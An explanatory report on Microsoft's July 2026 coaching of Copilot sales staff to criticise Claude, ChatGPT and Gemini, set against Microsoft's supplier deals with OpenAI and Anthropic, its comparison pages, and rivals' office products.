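# Microsoft's coaching of sales staff to criticise rival AI products

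## Microsoft, Copilot and the AI companies it buys from

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that runs inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. It drafts documents, builds spreadsheets and slides, and answers questions about a company's own files. Its competitors include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. At internal sessions in July 2026, the start of its 2027 financial year, Microsoft coached sales staff to stress the shortcomings of those three companies' products when selling Copilot. Bloomberg first reported the sessions on 15 July.

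Two of the three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also Microsoft's suppliers. They trained the AI systems that produce many of Copilot's answers. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, rents computing power to Anthropic, and builds its own AI systems, which could replace some of what it gets from both.

Microsoft sells Copilot by the seat, or one paid licence per user. Citing reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter post *AI* that Copilot had over 30 million corporate users in October 2026, more than double the number at the start of the year. The telecoms company AT&T had about 18,000 seats. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's tool for programmers, is a separate product.

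### How Copilot answers a request

According to Microsoft's technical documentation, when an employee asks Copilot in Word to draft a project update, Copilot first looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Microsoft's software to an organisation's emails, chats and documents. It adds what it finds to the employee's request, sends the longer prompt to an AI model, and returns the model's answer to Word. The exchange stays in the employee's Copilot chat history.

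A model is the trained AI system that produces the answer, such as a version of Claude, GPT or Gemini. On its own, it has no access to last week's budget meeting or the contract in a colleague's folder. Supplying that material is called grounding. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* gives the sources for grounding as the customer's work data, the web and anything the user attaches. Microsoft calls the layer that handles the work data Work IQ. Copilot can draw only on what the employee already has permission to open, so it can't add salary files to the prompt if the employee can't open them.

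Some features let the user choose the model, while others use a model router, which is software that chooses one for each request. Parekh says Microsoft's router is meant to pick the cheapest model that can do the job without a loss of quality, and that most Office users leave the choice to it.

A poor answer may therefore mean that the grounding missed the right document, or that the model mishandled a document the grounding found. An employee who sees a bad paragraph in Word will often have no way to tell which happened.

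### The same model in two products

The product a customer buys combines a model with an interface, access to data and controls. The difference between a model and a product matters here because customers can get the same model in more than one product.

A company can buy Claude, for example, from Anthropic, and its staff can then use it in Anthropic's own app. To let Claude read their Microsoft 365 mail, files or calendar, the company sets up a connector, which gives an outside AI product access to that data. To use Claude in a spreadsheet, staff install an add-in such as Claude for Excel, which is Anthropic's software running inside Microsoft's program.

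The same company could buy Copilot and use Claude through it. Microsoft's guidance for administrators lists Excel and PowerPoint among the apps where Copilot can use Anthropic's models, with Word to follow in summer 2026. Microsoft handles the grounding, designs the interface and holds the contract with the customer.

A statement like "Copilot beats Claude in Excel" compares two products, and both may well run on Claude. If Copilot does come out ahead, the reason could be the software around the model. Similarly, someone convinced that Claude is the best model for spreadsheets still has to decide whether to buy it from Anthropic or from Microsoft.

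### OpenAI first, then Anthropic

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The partnership made Microsoft OpenAI's only provider of cloud computing and gave it an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that the companies dropped the cloud exclusivity in January 2025 but kept much of the original contract, including terms on OpenAI's API, which lets other developers build its models into their own software.

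The arrangement appealed to Microsoft because it could use OpenAI's models in Copilot at no extra cost. But by the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president and now the head of Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. Parekh quotes him as recalling, "At the time, that was heresy." Judson Althoff, Microsoft's commercial chief, objected to the price. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, came round to the idea after demonstrations in which Claude did better at some Office tasks. Lamanna also worried more generally that if Copilot was designed around one company's model for too long, it would come to depend on that model's particular behaviour.

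Microsoft (2025) announced on 24 September 2025 that it was adding Claude to Copilot. At first, customers could choose Claude Opus 4.1 in Researcher, the part of Copilot that compiles long reports from many sources, and either Opus 4.1 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom AI agents. OpenAI's models continued to power Copilot, and Claude was available only to customers who opted in. Claude ran outside Microsoft's systems and under Anthropic's terms of service, so a company that turned it on was in effect dealing with a second vendor.

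Two months later, on 18 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to contract for up to one gigawatt of further capacity. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft also promised to keep Claude available across the Copilot family, including GitHub Copilot. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner, so Anthropic did not become dependent on Azure in the way that OpenAI once had.

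On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor of Microsoft, an outside company that processes customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and answers to Microsoft for how it does so. From then on, Microsoft's product terms and data protection terms covered Claude in Copilot, and Microsoft switched the models on by default for most commercial customers. It left them off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association countries and the United Kingdom, and did not offer them in its government clouds. The UK exception is about to end. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report in The Register that UK organisations will get Claude unless an administrator has turned it off.

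The contract changed more than the technical arrangement did. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and licensing, notes that a Copilot request to Claude still leaves Azure for Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States. OpenAI's models normally run in Azure, but in June 2026 Microsoft made OpenAI a subprocessor for some Copilot services. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) explains that OpenAI's own infrastructure can therefore handle some requests.

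### The end of OpenAI's exclusivity

While Microsoft was taking on a second supplier, OpenAI was looking for other clouds. According to the timeline in index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*, Microsoft and OpenAI reached a new agreement in October 2025 that covered, among other things, OpenAI's freedom to run some of its products elsewhere. In November OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI, on conditions that included exclusive hosting of certain OpenAI technology. Microsoft disputed this exclusivity the same day, and in March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action.

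The two companies settled the matter with an amended agreement, which Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April. Its main terms were these:

- OpenAI may serve all its products to customers through any cloud provider. Azure remains its primary cloud and gets new products first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
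- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue.
- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap.

The amendment partly formalised what was already happening, since OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google Cloud (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The change to the licence probably matters more for Copilot. Microsoft has a secure supply of OpenAI's models for six more years, but OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal*. That makes it hard for Copilot salespeople to argue that Microsoft has a model nobody else can offer. They have to rely more on what Microsoft builds around the model, or on price.

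### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft had meanwhile been working on a third source of models, its own. According to Parekh, it began looking for a backup to OpenAI in 2024, when Mustafa Suleyman joined from the start-up Inflection, and its plan for a line of in-house models under him, the MAI models, dates from November 2025. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) reports that Microsoft presented one of them, MAI-Thinking-1, at its 2026 Build developer conference and said that people in blind tests had preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

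By early July, Microsoft was using its own MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some app features, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). That report appeared about a week before news of the sales sessions came out. In November, Microsoft released more models, for coding, cybersecurity, images, voice and transcription. This was five months after its first launch of seven models, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026).

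### Partner, customer and rival in late 2026

Microsoft now owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to Parekh. It also licenses OpenAI's technology and is its main cloud supplier, and Parekh puts OpenAI's Azure commitment at $250 billion. The two companies also compete for office customers, who can pay for ChatGPT or Copilot seats and may not want both.

Microsoft and Anthropic are each other's customers. Microsoft is on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for the models in Copilot. Anthropic's commitment to Azure is much larger, and it has grown since it was announced at $30 billion. Anthropic's IPO filing of 2 November 2026 lists a minimum of $44.9 billion for November 2026 to June 2033, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). A further filing on 10 November raised the figure to $49.2 billion, according to the Chinese finance site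 东方财富网's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026).

Sean calculates that the earlier minimum comes to about $6.7 billion a year, roughly three times what Microsoft pays for Claude. The comparison is loose because it sets an average over almost seven years against one year's spending. On these numbers, though, Anthropic is the bigger customer of the two. It owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, but it can cancel any block that Microsoft fails to deliver.

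The two companies have also come to compete more directly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils Office Tools Ahead of IPO, Taking on Microsoft* (2026) reported that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic introduced its own office tools, among them a spreadsheet called Claude Sheets, software for making dashboards and an assistant that joins video calls. Nicholas Lin, a product head at Anthropic, described Claude Sheets as fairly basic and said the company's add-ins for existing spreadsheet programs would be better for complex work such as financial modelling, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic将发布办公套件整合AI功能 对抗微软、谷歌* (2026). Anthropic therefore still relies on Microsoft's Excel to serve more demanding users.

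Google does not supply models to Copilot. It competes with Microsoft by selling its own model, Gemini, as well as office software and cloud services. It also has a large interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google's cloud is more than twice its commitment to Microsoft's. Because Anthropic runs some of its servers in Google's data centres, a request that an employee types into Copilot in Excel can end up on a Google machine.

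## What Microsoft told its sales staff and the case behind it

### The July sessions

The sessions began on Tuesday 14 July 2026, when executives presented the strategy for the new financial year to the sales force. Staff were to point out rivals' weaknesses and stress that Microsoft's own models are cheaper and more efficient. IT之家's *微软主动出击推销自家AI，销售要掌握OpenAI、谷歌、Anthropic的不足* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report, gives the exact date. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Coaches Sales Staff to Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic*, the fullest retelling in English, refers to several presentations that week.

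Jay Parikh, an executive vice president, gave the staff the slogan that TechRadar used as its title, *Everyone else is selling parts — we’re selling the full end-to-end system*. He wanted everyone to tell customers that story during fiscal 2027. TechRadar takes the system to mean cloud infrastructure, applications, security, and AI models from Microsoft and other companies, which a customer would otherwise have to piece together. On this account, the parts include models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Microsoft also sells.

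Jacob Andreou, the executive vice president in charge of Copilot, showed Copilot and Claude side by side in Microsoft's Office apps and described Claude as slower, less accurate and lacking the security integrations that large companies need. He also said that his team was working to make the Copilot app more competitive.

It is not entirely clear whether Andreou was comparing models or products. The Next Web's *Microsoft is coaching its salespeople to talk down the models* reports that he criticised Anthropic's model. Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft trains sales staff to steer customers away from OpenAI, Anthropic*, calls Claude a chatbot in one sentence and a model in the next. A side-by-side comparison inside Office apps is almost certainly between products, most likely Copilot and Anthropic's add-ins. If so, Andreou could criticise Claude for Excel without criticising the Claude models that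 run inside Copilot.

Satya Nadella told staff that customers would care a great deal over the coming year about tracking their AI spending and using cheaper models.

Andreou had run Copilot for only four months at that point. He joined Microsoft in 2025 after leading product at the social media company Snap, and was promoted in March 2026. *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he oversaw 11,000 people by late June. He still held the post on 1 October, when *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) described a reshuffle that also put Microsoft 365's design chief under him. The heads of Office and Teams moved under Charles Lamanna, so Andreou runs Copilot but not the apps in which he compared it with Claude.

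Parikh was formerly Meta's engineering chief. The July reports give only his rank, but The Biggish's *Microsoft pushes Claude Code internally while selling GitHub Copilot externally* names him as head of CoreAI, the division that builds Microsoft's AI platform and developer tools.

### A single report from internal documents

Everything known about what the executives said comes from one Bloomberg article of Wednesday 15 July, which cited internal documents, according to PYMNTS. The news aggregator AInauten reproduces the article's headline, *Microsoft Gives Sellers Tips to Knock Down Anthropic, OpenAI*, and its opening line. TechCrunch covered the story the same day, and other outlets then worked from Bloomberg, TechCrunch or both. Nearly all of them repeat Parikh's line, but this does not independently confirm it.

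The retellings also disagree about Unilever, the consumer goods company Nadella offered as an example of a customer saving money. PYMNTS reports that Unilever replaced an advanced model with a cheaper Microsoft one and expects to save $300 million. Outlook Business reports that Unilever cut costs by about $300 million by automating claims processing on Microsoft's platform, and later switched to the cheaper model. In that version, most or all of the saving came from automation rather than the change of model.

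TechCrunch asked Microsoft and Anthropic for comment, and neither had replied when The Next Web published its account. None of the other retellings includes a response from Microsoft.

The account comes from a single source, so its exact wording calls for caution. The gist is probably right, since Bloomberg attributed specific remarks to named executives and Microsoft makes very similar claims about Claude in public. But the slides and the test behind Andreou's comparison are not public, and nobody outside Microsoft knows which tasks he chose, which versions of the two products he used, how often he ran them or how much slower Claude was. The reports also name OpenAI and Google as targets but include no specific criticism of ChatGPT or Gemini from the sessions. Microsoft's own marketing is the nearest substitute.

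### Microsoft's argument in its own terms

Microsoft publishes three web pages that compare Copilot with Claude Enterprise, ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise, the versions its rivals sell to large organisations. All three use the tagline "Not all AI is built for work", and together they show what Parikh meant by a full system.

Suppose a manager wants slides on last quarter's sales. The right figures might be in a workbook, an email thread or a meeting transcript. Microsoft argues that Copilot can find them because Work IQ covers all of these, along with information about who works with whom. In Microsoft's account, Copilot can infer which material matters, whereas Claude relies on the user to point to it.

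Copilot edits the slides inside PowerPoint, in the company's template, and colleagues share one version in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. A product that works outside those apps may produce a new file on the manager's computer. Colleagues then pass copies around and lose track of which is current. Microsoft calls this "version sprawl".

Finally, if the sales figures are confidential, the slides should be too. Copilot inherits the permissions, sensitivity labels and audit records a company has already set up in Microsoft 365. An outside product has its own controls, which the company has to configure and check separately.

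A rival with a better model could still fail at any of these steps. That makes the argument stronger than a claim that Claude or ChatGPT is worse, because it still holds when Anthropic or OpenAI releases a better model. Microsoft also counts its outside suppliers as an advantage, noting on its Gemini page that Google offers only its own models. If one developer falls behind, a Copilot customer can change models and keep everything else.

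Microsoft also argues that a company that brings in Gemini Enterprise alongside Microsoft 365 pays for more licences, training and support, and that its staff have to switch between apps. It says Google's connectors keep a mirrored copy of the company's data outside its Microsoft 365 environment. With Copilot, administrators can manage AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) from one Microsoft console, Agent 365.

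Most of this depends on the customer already keeping its work in Microsoft 365. A company that writes in Google Docs and meets on Zoom would get much less from Work IQ, and Microsoft's argument about switching between apps would count against Copilot.

Nadella has since made the same case in public. Webindia123's *Parlay tech advances into real outcomes* (2026) reports that on 17 November he presented Microsoft as a complete provider of AI infrastructure for companies, with models, business data, development tools, security, governance and Azure in one place.

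### The claims, app by app

Microsoft says it gave both products the same prompts in each comparison. The table lists what Microsoft says went wrong with the rival. A dash means the page has no headline claim for that app.

| | Claude Enterprise | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | Add-in missed the document it needed, made no pivot table and applied no protections | Produced an inaccurate analysis and applied no protections | Did not work in Excel; made a new spreadsheet without formulas |
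| Word | Add-in inferred information incorrectly and applied no protections | Created a new local file | Did not work in Word; made a new file instead of updating the old one |
| PowerPoint | Add-in missed the content, ignored the template and lost the protections | Ignored the template and did not inherit protections | – |
| Outlook | Did not schedule meetings or resolve conflicts | – | – |
| Teams | Did not work in Teams or find the meeting transcript | Did not surface action items from meetings | – |
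| Confidential data | Did not enforce Purview policies and exposed confidential information | Did not enforce Purview policies and exposed confidential information | Did not enforce Purview protections; could not use an encrypted file that the user was allowed to open |

The Claude page also compares Copilot Cowork with Claude Cowork. Copilot Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud and works across the Microsoft 365 apps. Microsoft describes Claude Cowork as running from a desktop app on files stored on the user's machine. In the demonstration, Claude Cowork did not complete the actions requested in Outlook and Teams. Microsoft says Copilot Cowork combines Anthropic's model with Microsoft's controls, so the model is unlikely to be the difference it is selling.

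On the Gemini page, Microsoft also compares its Copilot Notebooks with Google's NotebookLM, a tool for working with a collection of documents. Microsoft says NotebookLM did not support real-time collaboration and relied on uploaded copies, which were no longer linked to the live files.

These claims support Andreou's three criticisms to very different degrees. The pages repeatedly mention missing security integrations, but the support for the accuracy criticism is less straightforward. In Excel and PowerPoint, Claude's reported failure began when it didn't find the right document, which is a failure of grounding. If the user had attached the document, the demonstration would instead have tested how well each product analyses material it already has. Only the Word claim describes Claude getting information wrong, and Microsoft does not say whether Claude had the right source.

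Microsoft gives no timings on the Claude page and does not claim there that Claude is slower. Andreou may have had unpublished measurements, but the public material does not help a customer check the speed claim in the pitch.

Microsoft's main complaint about Gemini Enterprise is that it does not work inside Word and Excel. That would matter a lot to a company whose staff do most of their work in those programs, but it has little bearing on whether Gemini is good at writing or analysis. Google also sells Gemini inside its own office software.

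### How Microsoft made the demonstrations

The evidence on all three pages is short videos. In the footnotes, Microsoft labels every one a "simulated video", and for all but one it adds that it shortened the sequences for demonstration purposes. It does not explain what "simulated" means. The word could refer to a staged office with invented files, which would be ordinary practice, or to a reconstruction of what happened on screen. Either way, viewers could not judge from a shortened video which product was faster.

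Microsoft captured the Claude videos between 24 April and 9 June 2026, so the newest was about five weeks old when Andreou spoke. No report connects his side-by-side comparison with these videos. The Gemini videos are older, from 16 to 23 March. The videos on the ChatGPT page date from 19 December 2025 to 17 August 2026, so Microsoft kept updating that page after the July sessions.

Several footnotes give two dates, such as 11 June and 17 August for the ChatGPT comparison in Word. If each date belongs to a different product, Microsoft compared versions more than two months apart, which is a long time for software that changes this often. The paired dates on the Claude page are at most a day apart.

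The footnotes do not give model versions, the number of attempts or how Microsoft chose its tasks. These omissions matter less for claims about features than for claims about accuracy. Whether Claude works in Teams, or whether ChatGPT respects a Purview label, is close to a yes-or-no question, so one honest demonstration can answer it for the day of the recording. But the same model can give a good answer on one attempt and a poor one on the next, so a single video is very little evidence of how often a product gets things right, particularly when the seller picked the task.

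AInauten advised small teams not to base decisions on feature comparisons from sales decks. It suggested that they check three things in their own setup: the model's quality on real tasks, the data and admin controls, and the total cost.

### Competing with OpenAI before July

Microsoft's salespeople had been competing with OpenAI for about three years by the time of the sessions. *OpenAI and Microsoft Are Partners, Until They Vie for the Same Customers*, which The Information published in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, described the two companies pitching nearly identical products to the same customers. Both sold access to OpenAI's models at the same price, so Microsoft's staff had to win customers away from OpenAI while praising its technology.

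OpenAI later began discounting business subscriptions to ChatGPT for customers who agreed to buy other OpenAI products, Holmes and Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Starts Selling ChatGPT at a Discount, Hurting Microsoft*. Microsoft did not usually discount as much, so its salespeople had a harder job and were frustrated.

In July 2025, just after Microsoft laid off 9,000 employees, Windows Central relayed a Business Insider report that the company planned to replace many of the salespeople it had cut with more technical staff. Microsoft reportedly wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google in selling AI tools.

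A closer precedent for the July coaching came in February 2026. On 5 February, OpenAI (2026) announced Frontier, a platform that lets companies build and manage AI agents. The agents can operate other companies' software, including Excel and PowerPoint. Judson Althoff, Microsoft's commercial chief, emailed staff in response. The Information, citing two employees who received the email, reported that Althoff told staff Microsoft was uniquely positioned to compete and gave them talking points on the advantages its agent tools might have over Frontier.

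The Information says that Althoff sent the email on Friday, without giving a date. SmarterX's *OpenAI’s Frontier Platform is Where AI Agents Become Your Coworkers* places it after Frontier's announcement, so it was most likely sent the next day, 6 February. The talking points are not public, but a comparison of the two products gives some idea of what they might have contained. *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found Microsoft's Agent 365 more tightly focused on security and governance, and Frontier better equipped for building, evaluating and improving agents. Security was also one of Andreou's themes five months later.

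By 20 February Microsoft had a public page comparing Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Takes Aim at ChatGPT*, a specialist's review of the page, lists claims quite different from the current ones. Microsoft said then that Copilot could reason over Teams meetings, knew a customer's reporting structure, respected sensitivity labels and could read SharePoint pages, which companies use for internal news. Microsoft has since replaced the headline claims about reporting structure and SharePoint pages with comparisons in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Andreou's attack on Claude also concerned these apps.

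The reviewer agreed with Microsoft that Copilot can reach far more of the information in Microsoft 365 than ChatGPT can, but thought rivals could match some of Copilot's advantages more easily than others. Copilot uses Teams meeting transcripts, for instance, but other companies' notetaking apps can produce their own transcripts and summaries. OpenAI could also retrieve a company's reporting structure fairly easily through Microsoft Graph. Files encrypted under a sensitivity label would be more difficult, because ChatGPT had no way to prove that it was allowed to open them for the user.

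OpenAI also criticised Microsoft. In an internal memo in April 2026, its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, praised the new partnership with Amazon and complained that Microsoft was holding OpenAI back, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026).

Microsoft had incentives both to sell Anthropic's models and to criticise its products. Early in 2026 it told Azure salespeople that sales of Anthropic's models would count towards their targets just as sales of Microsoft's own software did, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Spending on Anthropic Approaches $500 Million a Year*. An Azure salesperson could therefore meet a target by selling a customer access to Claude while a colleague selling Copilot told the same customer that Claude did poorly in Excel. The two pitches are compatible if the first is about the model and the second is about Anthropic's add-in,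 but a customer who hears both may not be easily convinced of that.

### Pressure from investors

Microsoft's shares had fallen 20% in 2026 by the time of the sessions, according to PYMNTS's account of the Bloomberg report. Investors' two main worries were that new AI tools might displace established software and that Microsoft was spending enormous sums on data centres. Herrera (2026), in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*, adds a third, Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI.

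The fear about software applies directly to Office. If employees can ask Claude to build a budget, their employer may come to see Claude as the product worth paying for and Excel as just a file format. Kahn (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI* that Microsoft launched Copilot Cowork and a new bundle of AI products in March partly to calm this fear. With Andreou's side-by-side comparison, sales staff could answer it by saying that Claude does worse than Copilot at Office work and that customers still need Microsoft's system around the model.

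Microsoft also has to show that customers will pay for what this spending is building. Its AI business was bringing in about $37 billion a year by April, up 123% on the year before, according to TechRadar. But Herrera reported in late June that only about 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers, or roughly 20 million, paid for Copilot features. Selling more Copilot seats would help to justify the data centres, and Microsoft avoids paying a supplier whenever its own models handle a request.

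The Next Web, which also mentions a $357 billion fall in Microsoft's market value, interprets the coaching as a message that this spending has produced results, because salespeople are to argue that the in-house models are better as well as cheaper. That goes a little further than the reported remarks. The executives called Microsoft's models cheaper and more efficient, but the claim about accuracy came from comparing Claude with Copilot, which also runs on other companies' models.

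Microsoft has not given its reasons, and investor concerns may not have been the main one. Companies commonly brief their sales staff at the start of a financial year, and these briefings normally include criticism of competitors. Althoff's email and the first version of the ChatGPT page also show that Microsoft was making much of the same argument months earlier. The fall in the share price explains the urgency better than it explains the argument itself, and it may also explain why Nadella spent his time on costs.

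Anthropic's new office tools unsettled investors again in November, but Microsoft's internal data on how many people used Claude in its Office apps looked less threatening, according to The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office*.

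## The case for buying from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google directly

Anthropic had not responded to Bloomberg's request for comment when the July report appeared, according to CXM's *Microsoft’s Sales Team Reportedly Gets a New Target*. The early accounts contain no reply from OpenAI or Google either. The case for buying directly from the three companies therefore comes mostly from their products and announcements, and from an internal OpenAI memo written three months before the sales sessions.

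### Claude inside Microsoft's apps

A customer can use Claude without leaving Office. Anthropic released its Excel add-in to business customers as a beta in November 2025 and added one for PowerPoint in February 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026). By early May the Excel, PowerPoint and Word add-ins were out of beta, and one for Outlook was in beta on all paid plans.

Claude appears in a sidebar next to the document. In Excel it reads workbooks with several tabs, writes working formulas and tracks every cell it changes. In Word its edits appear as tracked changes, so a lawyer reviewing a contract can accept or reject each one. In PowerPoint it uses the company's own layouts, fonts and colours. These descriptions come from Anthropic's *Claude for Microsoft 365*, the add-in's listing in Microsoft's own app marketplace.

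Claude carries one conversation from app to app. Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* describes a user who opens an email attachment, drafts a memo about it in Word, builds the analysis in Excel and turns it into slides without explaining the task again. If the user later changes an assumption in the spreadsheet, Claude updates the chart in the slides and the number in the memo. This works across open files, so the user still has to know which files matter.

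The connector partly solves that problem, because it lets Claude search SharePoint, Outlook and Teams. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to find a planning document, for example, or what colleagues said in Teams about a marketing campaign. On 7 July, a week before the sales sessions, Anthropic extended the connector so that Claude can also send email, manage calendar events, and create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, if administrators allow it. Anthropic added posting in Teams in September. But it notes that these tools do not support attachments, so Claude can't use the connector to email a finished report to a client.

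Some of Microsoft's criticisms of Claude are now out of date as a result. The videos on Microsoft's Claude page are from 24 April to 9 June, before the connector could change anything in Outlook or Teams. Microsoft also describes Claude Cowork as a desktop app that works on local files, but Anthropic began moving it to the web and mobile on 7 July, with sessions that run remotely.

Other criticisms are harder to settle from product descriptions. Microsoft says the Excel add-in made no pivot table, although Anthropic had supported pivot tables since November 2025. Microsoft also says Claude ignored the PowerPoint template, while Anthropic advertises that Claude can work within a template. Both companies could be right, since a feature can exist and still fail on a particular attempt.

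Companies can buy from Anthropic and still use Microsoft's products. They can use Anthropic's add-ins with a Claude account or connect them to Claude on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A company could turn down Copilot, install Anthropic's add-in in Excel and still get Claude through Microsoft's cloud.

### The November launch

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic unsettled Microsoft's investors by launching three products that gave Office users an alternative to working in Microsoft's apps. Until then, its main offer to those users had been help with documents inside the apps. Claude Sheets is a spreadsheet, Claude Whiteboards is a shared canvas for planning, and Claude Data makes dashboards from a company's data. Sheets and Whiteboards launched in beta and Data as a finished product, and all three came with every paid Claude plan, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft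 Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026).

Two days later Anthropic began releasing Claude Meetings, also in beta, to customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. Claude joins a video call as a visible participant, takes notes, answers questions and can produce documents or slides during the meeting. It started with Google Meet, so it did not yet compete with Copilot in Teams calls.

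In Claude Sheets, colleagues can edit the same cells at the same time. Claude outlines its own changes, and a user can select a range and ask why a total is higher than last month's. But APPSO's *Claude终于对Office全家桶动手了* (2026) lists serious limits. A sheet holds at most 100,000 cells and has no pivot tables, macros or live data connections, so a finance department could not move its main models into Claude Sheets. On a phone, users can do little more than read.

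Microsoft's shares still fell by as much as 3.5% during trading on 10 November, according to 信報's *AI丨Anthropic推出辦公室工具 微軟股價即挫*, and closed down 2.2%, 凤凰网 reports. About an hour after the market opened the next day, they were down another 2.2%, according to 每日经济新闻's *微软股价在上一交易日收跌2.2%后再跌2.2%* (2026). But the investor Bill Ackman still liked Microsoft's prospects, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic新品引发微软股价下跌 但阿克曼仍看好其前景* (2026).

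The worry makes more sense if it is about where people will work in future, rather than what Claude Sheets can do now. Anthropic says teams often used to finish Claude's first draft in another program, where Claude could no longer see their changes. If the draft stays in Claude, the assistant can keep helping with it. Microsoft makes much the same argument for Copilot, that an assistant works better where the documents are. But Microsoft already has the documents, so Anthropic has to persuade people to start new ones in Claude.

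### ChatGPT Enterprise, Frontier and Dresser's memo

OpenAI sells large companies an assistant, ChatGPT Enterprise, and a platform for AI agents, Frontier. Individual employees can use ChatGPT Enterprise for writing, research and analysis, whatever office software their company has. Frontier prompted Judson Althoff's email in February.

The case for OpenAI's Frontier is that office tasks rarely use only one company's software. Dealing with a late delivery, for example, might involve an email in Outlook, an order in a purchasing system and a customer record in Salesforce. OpenAI aims to automate work like this across applications, including Microsoft's, according to The Information. Copilot has an advantage when the answer is in a Microsoft 365 file, but a much smaller one when most of the steps happen in other software.

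OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, gave a more commercial reason to bypass Microsoft in her April 2026 memo to staff. She called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but wrote that it "has also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", Axios reported. For many customers, she wrote, that was Bedrock, Amazon's service for buying access to AI models. She described demand through the new Amazon partnership as "frankly staggering". Microsoft declined to comment.

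Dresser complained about distribution and did not claim that ChatGPT was better than Copilot. A company that already runs its systems on Amazon's cloud has security rules, contracts and trained staff there. If it can only get an OpenAI product through Azure, it has to set these up again or go without the product. Microsoft largely removed this obstacle at the end of April, when it agreed to let OpenAI serve all its products through any cloud. The memo is therefore better evidence that exclusivity had hurt OpenAI than that customers still have this problem.

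It also shows OpenAI replacing one exclusive arrangement with another. Under its deal with OpenAI, Amazon became the only outside cloud company that could distribute Frontier. A customer who objects to depending on Microsoft might not be much freer with OpenAI and Amazon.

Microsoft's rivals are not united either. In the same memo, Dresser accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue figures, exploiting fear and wanting "a small group of elites" to control AI.

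### Gemini with and without Microsoft 365

The first reason to buy from Google directly is that Copilot does not offer Gemini. A company can get Claude or GPT through Microsoft, but if it finds that Gemini suits its work best, it has to buy it elsewhere.

Google builds Gemini into Workspace, its suite of office apps. It also sells Gemini Enterprise, a separate product that can draw on data from outside Google, including a company's Microsoft 365 files.

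Google can offer a company that uses Workspace much the same thing as Microsoft does, because it makes the document and email software, the cloud and the model. Jay Parikh's claim that everyone else is "selling parts" is therefore less accurate for Google than for Anthropic or OpenAI. Google also controls the development of its main model, whereas Microsoft still depends on other companies for many of Copilot's answers. Microsoft replies that Gemini in Workspace and Gemini Enterprise do not share memory or context, and that Google's system is therefore less unified than it looks.

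A company that wants to keep Microsoft 365 can use Gemini through Gemini Enterprise without moving everyone's files and mail. Its weakness, as Microsoft points out, is that staff have to leave Word or Excel to use it. An analyst who asks questions about hundreds of documents and reads the answers may not mind.

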